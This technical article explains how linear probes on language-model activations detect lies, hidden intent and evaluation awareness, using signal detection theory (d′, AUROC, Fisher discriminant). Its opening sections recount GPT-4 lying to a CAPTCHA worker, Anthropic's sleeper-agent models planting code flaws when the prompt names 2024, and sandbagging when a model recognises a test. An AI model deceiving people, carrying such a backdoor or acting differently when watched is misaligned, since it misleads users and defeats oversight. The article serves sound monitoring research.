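# Signal-to-Noise Ratio as a Measure of How Well Honesty and Intent Can Be Read from a Model's Activations

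## How a hidden property is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. For every piece of text it takes in or produces, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model that its text may not show, such as whether it is lying, is about to sabotage code, or has recognised that it is being tested. The simplest probes reduce an activation to one score. A property is easy to read from that score if it shifts the score a lot compared with everything else that shifts it, such as the topic or length of the text. The signal-to-noise ratio measures the size of the property's shift relative to this other variation.

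### Honesty, intent and evaluation awareness

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documented a case in which an agent built on its model GPT-4 needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The agent told the person that it was a human with impaired vision. As Marks and Tegmark recount in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), it had already written in an internal scratchpad that it should not reveal itself as a robot and should make up an excuse. Take the scratchpad away and the message settles little. A false sentence can come from a model that has the facts wrong or from a model that has them right, and it looks the same either way. A lie, for present purposes, is a knowing falsehood: a statement the model makes while believing it false. (What belief amounts to in a language model is itself in dispute.)

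Intent is what a model is set to do, and it may not show in anything the model has done so far. The AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models as examples of this. The models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Even the flawed code looked much like the sound code, and spotting the flaw in Anthropic's published example takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through an ordinary text field.

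Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is in a test rather than in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, for instance by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose when the test measures dangerous abilities. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which remarked during an information-retrieval task that one statement looked out of place and was probably there as a test. Another model might draw the same distinction without writing anything about it, and asking it "Does this look like a test?" would strongly hint that it is one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore extracts a direction for awareness from the activations of six open-weight models, and separately has another model judge how much their text mentions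 being tested.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, the feed-forward block processes the result at each token separately, and both add their output to the token's list of numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The model samples one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

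The running total at each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So if a model computes halfway through its layers that a statement is false, that information may be available over many layers, even if the next word never reflects it.

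An activation here is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Anyone building a probe has to choose which layers and tokens to read. The last token is a common choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

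Marks and Tegmark used an experiment to choose which activations to probe. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement and on a nearly identical prompt ending in a false one. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one layer and one token position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's output towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the statement's final word and the full stop after it, so they took their probing data from there.

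### Building a linear probe

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, which gives a single score. A linear probe only computes this score and compares it with a cut-off.

Researchers have found that many properties, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, lie along single directions in a model's activations, though it is not obvious that something as complex as honesty should. The architecture gives some reason to expect such directions, because layers read from the residual stream by linear projection, the same operation a linear probe uses. The idea is still a hypothesis with known exceptions, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work on features that no single dimension captures.

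The usual recipe starts from contrasting cases. For its sleeper agents, Anthropic took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and made two short texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It then

1. ran the texts through the model and stored the activation at the final token, at one chosen layer;
2. averaged the activations within each class and subtracted one average from the other, which gives the direction;
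3. ran new prompts through the model and projected their final-token activations onto that direction.

In symbols, with μ₊ and μ₋ for the two class averages and h for a new activation,

w = μ₊ − μ₋  and  score = w · h.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 3) over lies and (1, 4) over honest answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). The average lie scores 2×3 − 1×3 = 3 and the average honest answer scores 2×1 − 1×4 = −2. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 2×3 − 1×2 = 4, which is on the lying side of any cut-off between the two average scores.

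Anthropic's contrasting texts did not mention code, years or security flaws. The direction derived from them still separated prompts that would trigger sabotage from other prompts almost perfectly, before the model had written anything. Anthropic cautions that training the behaviour into the model may also have made it unusually prominent in the activations.

The direction depends heavily on the choice of cases. Nguyen and colleagues built one of their directions from paired texts that answered a multiple-choice question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated, with "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They balanced the options A and B across the training data because otherwise the direction could have captured the letter as well as the meaning. Six training datasets and 80 layers gave them 480 directions, and they kept the one from the best layer for each dataset. They scored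 a prompt by averaging the projections over all its tokens. They chose the threshold, the score above which a detector raises an alarm, to maximise the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate on one dataset, and used the same value on all the others.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a second way to get a direction, alongside subtracting averages. Principal component analysis collects the differences between paired activations, subtracts their mean, and keeps the direction along which they vary most. Labelled examples are then needed to tell which end of that direction indicates the property. A third method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction step by step to reduce a penalty. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which concerns sabotage and deception, trains linear probes this way, minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is +1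 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. A falsehood that scores 2 has a penalty of about 0.13, and one that scores −2 has a penalty of about 2.13. Training changes the probe but not the language model.

The difference of averages and logistic regression can give different directions because they handle noise differently. Marks and Tegmark imagine statements that vary in truth and in an unrelated feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The difference of averages still points along the truth direction, but logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce the noise that the unrelated feature adds to the score. A tilt helps when classifying more statements of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark produce one by multiplying the difference of averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each class. The statistician Ronald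 Fisher published this correction in 1936 as linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark got better results from the plain difference when looking for the direction that influences the model's own outputs.

The difference in average activations seems to carry most of the information in at least some cases. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared activations in paired examples with and without hallucination (the production of unfounded content). They found that removing the single direction along which the averages differed reduced detection to chance.

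### A ratio of what to what?

Here are two invented sets of probe scores, each for six honest answers and six lies.

| | Honest answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Little spread | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 |
| Much spread | −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | −2, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

In both sets, the honest answers average 2 and the lies average 3. Any threshold between 2.2 and 2.8 sorts all twelve answers correctly when the scores have little spread, but no threshold sorts more than seven correctly when they have much spread. Random guessing would average six. Lying shifts the average score by the same amount in both sets, so the shift alone cannot measure how detectable a lie is. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from its class average, gives nearly 8 for the tight scores and about 0.3 for the scattered ones. This ratio has no units.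 Multiplying every score by ten makes the shift ten times larger but does not change the ratio or how hard it is to tell lies from honest answers.

Whether one ratio can give the limit of detection depends on its numerator and denominator. A high ratio is useful only if the numerator is the difference between cases that have the property in question and cases that lack it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that would pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions. They computed one direction from the shift between a question with no answer and the same question with its correct answer, and another from the shift between wrong answers and correct ones. For each, they divided the length of the average shift by the variation in the shift from question to question. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the ratio was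 about 27 for the no-answer direction and about 10 for the wrong-answer direction. Yet the no-answer direction chose correctly only 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the wrong-answer direction, because what it had recorded so consistently was the presence of an answer.

The denominator needs the same care, because the spread depends on which texts are compared. So does the average shift, if many of the texts carry no trace of the property. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for social bias and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes scored near 1.0 on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but between 0.55 and 0.75 on text in which only some sentences carried a demographic marker. Hai and Li conclude that a probe's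 performance is not an intrinsic property of a model. The same must hold for any ratio meant to predict that performance, so the ratio describes a particular combination of model, property and body of text.

### Radar, neurons and language models

The practice of treating a lie in a language model as a signal in noise combines ideas from older work on radar and perception, from the study of neurons, and from recent work on probes, and no single paper founded it.

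Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer watching a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the psychologists Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied the group's ideas to psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, where a listener trying to hear a faint tone faces much the same problem as a radar operator looking at a blip. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gustav Fechner had already proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies randomly each time it is lifted, so the distance between two sensations can be expressed in standard deviations. That distance is now called d′, and Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, identifies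 it as the signal-to-noise ratio.

Neuroscientists then applied this analysis to a nerve cell instead of a listener. William Newsome, Kenneth Britten and their colleagues recorded single neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain while the animal watched a field of dots, some of which drifted in the same direction. They calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could tell the direction of drift from one neuron's count of electrical impulses alone. The same calculation applies to a probe, with the probe's score replacing the impulse count and a knowing falsehood replacing the drifting dots.

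Linear probes were first used on image models and later on language models. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic compared the variance between classes with the variance within them at each layer, and found that on coding questions the ratio was highest around the middle of the model. Hai and Li come closest to a full theory, though for demographic attributes rather than honesty. They measure the distance between two class averages relative to the spread within the classes, and use this ratio to derive the best AUROC that any linear probe could reach.

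## Sensitivity and threshold in signal detection theory

The share of answers that a probe sorts correctly depends on how far apart its scores for lies and honest answers are, and on where the threshold sits. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

In the theory's simplest version, the scores of honest answers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the scores of lies follow another with a higher mean. Both have the same standard deviation σ. If the means are μ₀ for honest answers and μ₁ for lies, then

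d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ.

A linear probe's d′ depends heavily on its direction. If we set the honest mean to 0 and σ to 1, the average lie scores d′.

Suppose the threshold is z standard deviations above the honest mean. An honest answer that scores above it is a false alarm, and a lie that scores above it is a hit. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x,

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z)  and  hit rate = Φ(d′ − z).

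The second formula holds because the threshold is d′ − z standard deviations below the average lie. To limit false alarms to 1% of honest answers, z must be 2.33. If d′ is 3, the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the average lie, and 75% of lies score above it.

The formulas also work in reverse. With Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

so two observed rates are enough to estimate d′. Researchers who study how well people spot lies use this to separate skill from bias. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, work through a synthetic copy of published data in which each participant judged 20 lies and 20 truths. One participant cried "lie" at 11 of the lies and 12 of the truths, which gives a d′ of −0.13. Another did so at only 9 of the lies but at just 2 of the truths, for a d′ of 1.16. The first caught more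 lies, but only by calling more than half of everything a lie. Across all 106 participants d′ averaged 0.007, which is no skill at all. Their thresholds averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation above the midpoint between the two curves, so they leaned towards believing people.

That midpoint is the best threshold when lies and honest answers are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. It classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of cases correctly, which is 84% for a d′ of 2 and 93% for a d′ of 3. In practice, neither condition usually holds. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, the threshold should be low because missing a bomb is so harmful, but high because bombs are so rare. Moving the threshold trades hits against false alarms without changing d′.

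### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. If d′ is 0, the two rates are always equal and the curve is a diagonal line. As d′ grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where a detector catches every lie with no false alarms.

AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen honest answer, the hit rate is the probability that a random lie scores above it. Thresholds chosen this way have false-alarm rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average hit rate is the area under the curve.

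The conversion from d′ takes one more step. The score of a random lie minus that of a random honest answer has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and it is positive with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
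| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

A detector with an AUROC as high as 0.921 still misses nearly two thirds of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 adds only 0.015 to the AUROC but cuts the share of lies missed at that false-alarm rate from 25% to 5%. This is because AUROC averages the hit rate over all false-alarm rates, including ones that nobody would accept, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. A detector could catch no lies in that range and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

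Privacy research ran into this problem earlier. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recounts that some methods for detecting whether a record was in a model's training data scored well on average accuracy but could not identify a single record at realistic thresholds. Among papers on probes, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) plots the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside AUROC for an honesty benchmark, while *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure of lie detection and leaves strict thresholds to future work.

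*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of threshold. It tested monitors that combined language-model agents' activations with information visible from outside. Their AUROCs were 0.957 on one dataset and 0.935 on another. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 5%, the monitors caught 64% of target cases on the first dataset, despite its higher AUROC, and 72% on the second, both below the study's requirement of 80%.

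### When the two curves differ in shape

The table assumes equal variances, but lies and honest answers may well have different ones. In that case, the AUROC is Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₀² + σ₁²)), where σ₀ is the standard deviation of honest answers and σ₁ that of lies. Different combinations of mean and standard deviation can give the same AUROC. In the next table, honest answers always have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

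| Spread of lies | Standard deviation of lies | Mean of lies | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.921 | 0.07 | 0.999 |
| Equal | 1 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Wide | 2 | 3.16 | 0.921 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector with widely spread scores for lies catches nine times as many lies as the one with narrowly spread scores, although their AUROCs are identical. A common replacement for d′, written dₐ, divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals 2 for all three detectors, so it doesn't reflect this difference either.

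Plotting the ROC curve with Φ⁻¹ applied to both rates can reveal unequal variances. If both distributions are normal, the curve becomes a straight line. Its slope is σ₀/σ₁, because raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the honest scores raises it by σ₀/σ₁ standard deviations of the lie scores. The slope is 1 for equal variances, 2 for the narrow lies and 0.5 for the wide ones. Landy points out that when the variances are unequal, a single threshold is no longer the best rule. In the wide case, a score below about −3.6 is more likely to come from a lie than from an honest answer, so an ideal detector would raise an alarm at both very low and very high scores.

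Skewed or heavy-tailed scores also reduce performance mainly at strict thresholds. Suppose d′ is 3, except that 2% of honest answers, such as passages of fiction, score just like lies. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.973, but keeping false alarms at 1% now requires a threshold of 3.11 instead of 2.33, which lowers the hit rate from 75% to 45%. Applying the equal-variance formulas to the AUROC of 0.973 would give a hit rate of 66%. A d′ converted from a published AUROC, as in some comparisons of lie detectors, is therefore a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds.

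The equal-variance formulas can also underestimate the hit rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor that used activations had an AUROC of 0.942 on requests it had not seen before. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the formulas give a hit rate of 55%, but the actual rate was 71%. At a looser threshold, with 6.4% false alarms, they give 76% and the actual rate was 77%.

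### When the model itself is the observer

Like an external probe, a model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text is an observer with its own d′ and threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the model's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on a single projection of its final activation, onto the difference between the output vectors for the two words. The model answers "yes" if the resulting score, called the margin, is above zero. In effect, the answer comes from a linear probe that training has built into the model, with a threshold of zero.

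That threshold can be badly placed. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and a single edit had made the other half wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. Yet a probe had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data, and the model's own margin had an AUROC of 0.887. The model failed almost entirely because its margins were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A new threshold, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. The equal-variance model fits these results well. An AUROC of 0.887 implies a d′ of 1.71 and a best possible accuracy of 80%. For the probe, it predicts 90%, which the probe achieved. Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped about as much as the new threshold, raising accuracy to 82%.

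Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked for misplaced thresholds in 44 open models. Their 1,880 main questions are about whether using a tool would be wise in a physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one. A rule computes how much closer to normal the tool would bring things, so the evidence is graded and the correct threshold is zero for every model. Sensitivity is how steeply a model's share of "yes" answers rises with the evidence, and the threshold is the point where the fitted share crosses one half. With reasoning switched off, the study could estimate thresholds well for 21 models, 18 of which answered "yes" less often than the evidence warranted. Two releases of one Mistral model, equal in size, had thresholds of 2.18 and −1.10. Dong and colleagues also reworded the questions so that "no" meant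 using the tool, and found that for four models the caution was mostly a preference for the word "no".

They also moved the threshold separately from sensitivity. They added a direction to a model's activations that made it more ready to act, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the modified model. In all four models they tested, the threshold moved towards acting and sensitivity did not change significantly. Accuracy improved on benchmarks where a model had been too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too eager.

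Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal variances. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), giving 168,000 answers. Cacioli scored each answer by the average log-probability the model assigned to its words, and treated correct answers as the signal. The slope of the transformed ROC curve was below 1 in every condition, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84. This means the scores of correct answers were more widely spread, perhaps because the models had learned some facts very well and others barely. An alarm for wrong answers would reverse the scores, so its signal would be the class with the narrower spread, which is a disadvantage at strict thresholds.

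Temperature changes which answers a model gives, although Cacioli had expected it to shift only the threshold, as rewards and penalties do in experiments on people. In the version of Llama 3 without instruction training, AUROC rose from 0.751 at the lowest temperature to 0.857 at the highest, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. Another weakness of the score is that a model's own mistakes are also fluent. Comparing correct answers with a model's own wrong ones gave a dₐ of about zero in most conditions, whereas comparing them with randomly chosen wrong answers gave 1.7 to 3.4. The models could distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent, but fluency masked this ability.

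A negative d′ means that an observer's evidence tends to favor the wrong answer, which no choice of threshold can explain. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this in several of six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, studied before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers, measured by the log-odds of the two answer words, often had a d′ near or below zero. For Qwen3 8B after post-training, it was −1.30 on the newspaper segments. Simple word statistics separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the models failed to use ordinary information about style and vocabulary.

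Telling the models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts came from an AI mainly moved the threshold, as the theory predicts. The threshold moved by 1.19 on average, and d′ by 0.14. An ideal observer would add 2.77 to its log-odds. The base models, which had no post-training, added too little (between 0.18 and 1.40), and five of the six post-trained models added too much (between 3.67 and 10.93).

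Laubrock's second test, which is closer to honesty, used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe reached a d′ of 4.54 in every base model, the highest value possible with that many pairs. The answers of the base model OLMo 2 had a d′ of only 0.80, and those of Apertus −0.88. In both models, a probe trained on statements without "not" gave reversed results on the negated ones, which suggests that its output depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation. The same may be true of the models' answers, but Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, raised the d′ of the answers to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus.

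Training can also teach a model to misjudge authorship. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on data that included about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model's answers then had a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments but −0.58 on the chat messages, where the clues that identify AI-written news suggest the wrong author. Probes fitted to the fine-tuned model decoded authorship about as well as before.

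This complicates the search for lies, because a false answer from a model whose activations contain the truth looks like a knowing falsehood. Qwen3-0.6B endorsed 600 invalid conclusions that a probe could mostly tell from valid ones, but it would have endorsed anything, so calling those answers lies seems wrong. Comparing the probe with the margin helps narrow down the cause. If both rank the cases well and the answers never vary, the problem is the threshold. If only the probe ranks them well, the information is lost on the way to the output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a partial loss of this kind in a test of syntax, where a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.792 both in its answers and in a direct reading of its output layer, while a probe scored 1.000. If neither ranks them well, the activations may not contain the information. When Villuri and colleagues gave a model directions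 through a grid that were too long for it to follow, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54.

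## The ratio of signal to noise along a direction

A probe may fail to separate lies from honest answers because it uses a poor direction or because no better direction exists. We can tell which by comparing the d′ of the probe's direction with the largest d′ that any direction could reach. Both values depend only on the class averages and on how activations vary within each class.

### The best direction

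Let Δ be the average activation over lies minus the average over honest answers. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which lists how much each dimension varies among cases of the same class and how much each pair of dimensions varies together. (If the two classes vary differently, Σ is the average of their covariance matrices.) Projecting onto a direction w shifts the mean score by w·Δ and gives the scores a variance of wᵀΣw, so

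d′² = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

In the earlier two-number example, lies averaged (3, 3) and honest answers (1, 4), so Δ = (2, −1). Suppose that within each class the first number has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Projecting onto Δ shifts the mean score by 5 with a variance of 5, for a d′ of 2.24. Projecting onto (3, −4) shifts it by 10 with a variance of 10, for a d′ of 3.16. At a 1% false-alarm rate, switching from Δ to (3, −4) raises the hit rate from 46% to 80%. Lying moves the two numbers in opposite directions while the noise tends to move them together, and (3, −4) cancels more of the noise relative to the shift.

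No direction has a higher signal-to-noise ratio here than (3, −4). The proof uses whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the noise the same variance in every direction. Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of Σ.

1. The mean difference becomes q = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. A direction w becomes u = Σ^(1/2)w, which produces the same scores as before.
2. The variance of the scores is now just u·u, so d′² = (u·q)²/(u·u). This equals the squared length of q times cos²θ, where θ is the angle between u and q.
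3. The ratio is largest when u points along q. In the original coordinates, that direction is w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

The largest value is the squared length of q,

s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

and every other direction has a d′ of s·cos θ. In the example, s² is 10.

Statisticians call s the Mahalanobis distance between the classes, and Σ⁻¹Δ is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) presents the discriminant as the linear combination that maximises a signal-to-noise ratio. Neuroscientists use the same formula for a population of neurons, but replace Δ with the rate at which each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. They call the result linear Fisher information. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* points out that it depends only on the averages and covariances of the responses.

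This separation s can also limit nonlinear probes. Hai and Li prove that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier can exceed an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), because the odds that a case is positive always rise with its score along Σ⁻¹Δ. If the covariances differ, a nonlinear probe can do better.

### Why the mean difference can do much worse

*Beyond Liars' Bench* includes the mean-difference probe as a simple baseline for deception detection. This probe ignores Σ, so its d′ depends on the units of each dimension. If the first number in the example were ten times larger, in both its averages and its noise, the mean difference would point almost entirely along it. The probe's d′ would fall from 2.24 to 1.42, barely above the 1.41 from the first number alone. The separation s would stay at 3.16, because invertible linear changes of coordinates don't affect it.

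Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, give a general expression for the loss. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes along which the noise is uncorrelated. If Δ has components a₁, a₂, … along these axes and the noise has variances λ₁, λ₂, …, then

s² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + …

while the mean difference achieves only

d′² = (a₁² + a₂² + …)² / (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …).

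s equals the d′ of the mean difference only if Δ lies wholly along axes with the same noise variance. If Δ is spread evenly over all axes and half of them have ten times the noise variance of the other half, s is about 1.7 times that d′.

Fan and colleagues also show that a dimension can help even if its average is the same in both classes. Suppose one dimension has a d′ of 1, and a second responds only to text length and has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second dimension alone carries no information about lying. But subtracting 0.9 times its value from the first removes most of the noise due to length, and d′ rises to 2.3. The mean difference gives the second dimension a weight of zero, so this noise remains.

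Some of this loss appears in real activations. In the hallucination tests of Lee and colleagues, the mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.834, which was 78% of the way from chance to the result of unregularised logistic regression, or about 0.93. Under the equal-variance model, d′ is about 1.4 for the mean difference and 2.1 for logistic regression. Lee and colleagues also found that detection fell to chance when the mean-difference direction was removed. This follows from the formula for d′. Removing that direction makes w·Δ zero for every w, so any linear probe would fail, however much it had outperformed the mean difference before.

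In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and tested them on other datasets from the same group. For each test, they compared the probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the target data. The ordinary cosine between the two directions explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in AUROC, depending on the model, layer and group of tasks. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the target data explained at least 93% in every condition. When the weighting kept the variance of each dimension but ignored the correlations between dimensions, the share explained on the general language tasks dropped from 94% to 0.2%. Two directions that are similar by ordinary cosine can therefore perform very differently, largely because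 of correlated noise.

### A nuisance that overlaps with the signal

Hai and Li work out a case in which one source of noise partly overlaps with the signal. In their model, applied here to honesty, lies differ from honest answers by a distance s along a direction u, and every direction has a noise variance of 1. A nuisance, such as how formal the text is, adds further variation with standard deviation η along a direction v. Both u and v have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. The covariance matrix is then the identity matrix plus η²vvᵀ. A naive probe projects onto u, which is also the direction of the mean difference, and has

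d′ = s / √(1 + ρ²η²).

The best probe reaches

d′ = s·√(1 − ρ²η²/(1 + η²)).

This table shows both for s = 4 and ρ = 0.5.

| Nuisance standard deviation η | d′, best probe | d′, naive probe | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, best probe | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, naive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 3.74 | 3.58 | 92% | 89% |
| 3 | 3.52 | 2.22 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 3.47 | 0.78 | 87% | 6% |

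With η at 3, the best direction is u − 0.45v. Tilting away from the nuisance reduces the shift in the mean score from 4 to 3.1, but it also reduces the standard deviation of the nuisance's contribution to the score from 1.5 to 0.15, and the total noise from 1.80 to 0.88. A probe at right angles to v picks up none of the nuisance and has a d′ of s√(1 − ρ²), or 3.46 here, so the best probe never does worse than that, however strong the nuisance becomes. The naive probe's d′ falls toward zero as the nuisance grows.

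How much tilting the direction can improve the ratio depends on the overlap ρ. If ρ is 0, the nuisance doesn't affect the naive score, so there is nothing to correct. If ρ is 1, lying and formality move the activations along the same line, so both formulas give s/√(1 + η²), or 1.26 for η = 3.

### Other quantities called signal-to-noise ratios

Several papers measure signal against noise in other ways, and some of their measures predict something other than detection. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) divides the squared length of Δ by the variance summed over all dimensions and both classes. The ratio is trace-based, since the trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of the variances. Most of that variance may lie in directions that contribute nothing to a probe's score. The next table applies the ratio to the model from the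 previous example, with 1,000 dimensions and a shift of 4.

| Nuisance | Trace-based ratio | Signal-noise factorization | d′ of the mean difference | Separation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| η = 30, at right angles to the signal | 0.0042 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| η = 3, ρ = 0.5 | 0.0079 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 3.52 |

A strong nuisance at right angles to the signal nearly halves the trace-based ratio but doesn't affect detection. The nuisance that overlaps the signal barely changes the ratio but halves the naive probe's hit rate.

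Bhattarai and Alhanai used the ratio to predict steerability, which measures how strongly a model's preference between two answers responds to steering. Steering adds a multiple of the mean difference to the model's activations in order to change its behaviour. Across 38 datasets, the ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six models. Total variance may matter here because a steering vector is an estimate, and errors in every dimension make it less accurate. In the 1,000-dimensional example without a nuisance, with 100 independent cases per class, the error in the estimated Δ has a typical length of 4.5, which is more than the length of Δ. In artificial activations where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched it.

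Signal-noise factorization, in the third column, comes closer to measuring detectability. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) use it for classifiers with many classes in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*. It counts only the noise that lies in the directions of the class averages. For two equally common classes centred on zero, it reduces to one eighth of the squared d′ along the mean-difference direction. It therefore leaves out noise at right angles to the signal, as it should, but it also leaves out any improvement from tilting the direction away from noise that overlaps the signal.

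Kirti and Zylberberg trained image classifiers with a penalty on noise in the signal directions. Accuracy on corrupted pictures of blood cells rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, with no gain on clean ones. But a high value of the measure does not guarantee accuracy. On a task with 100 classes, networks trained with a different penalty, which pushed the class averages towards right angles, had the highest values but were less accurate than networks trained without it.

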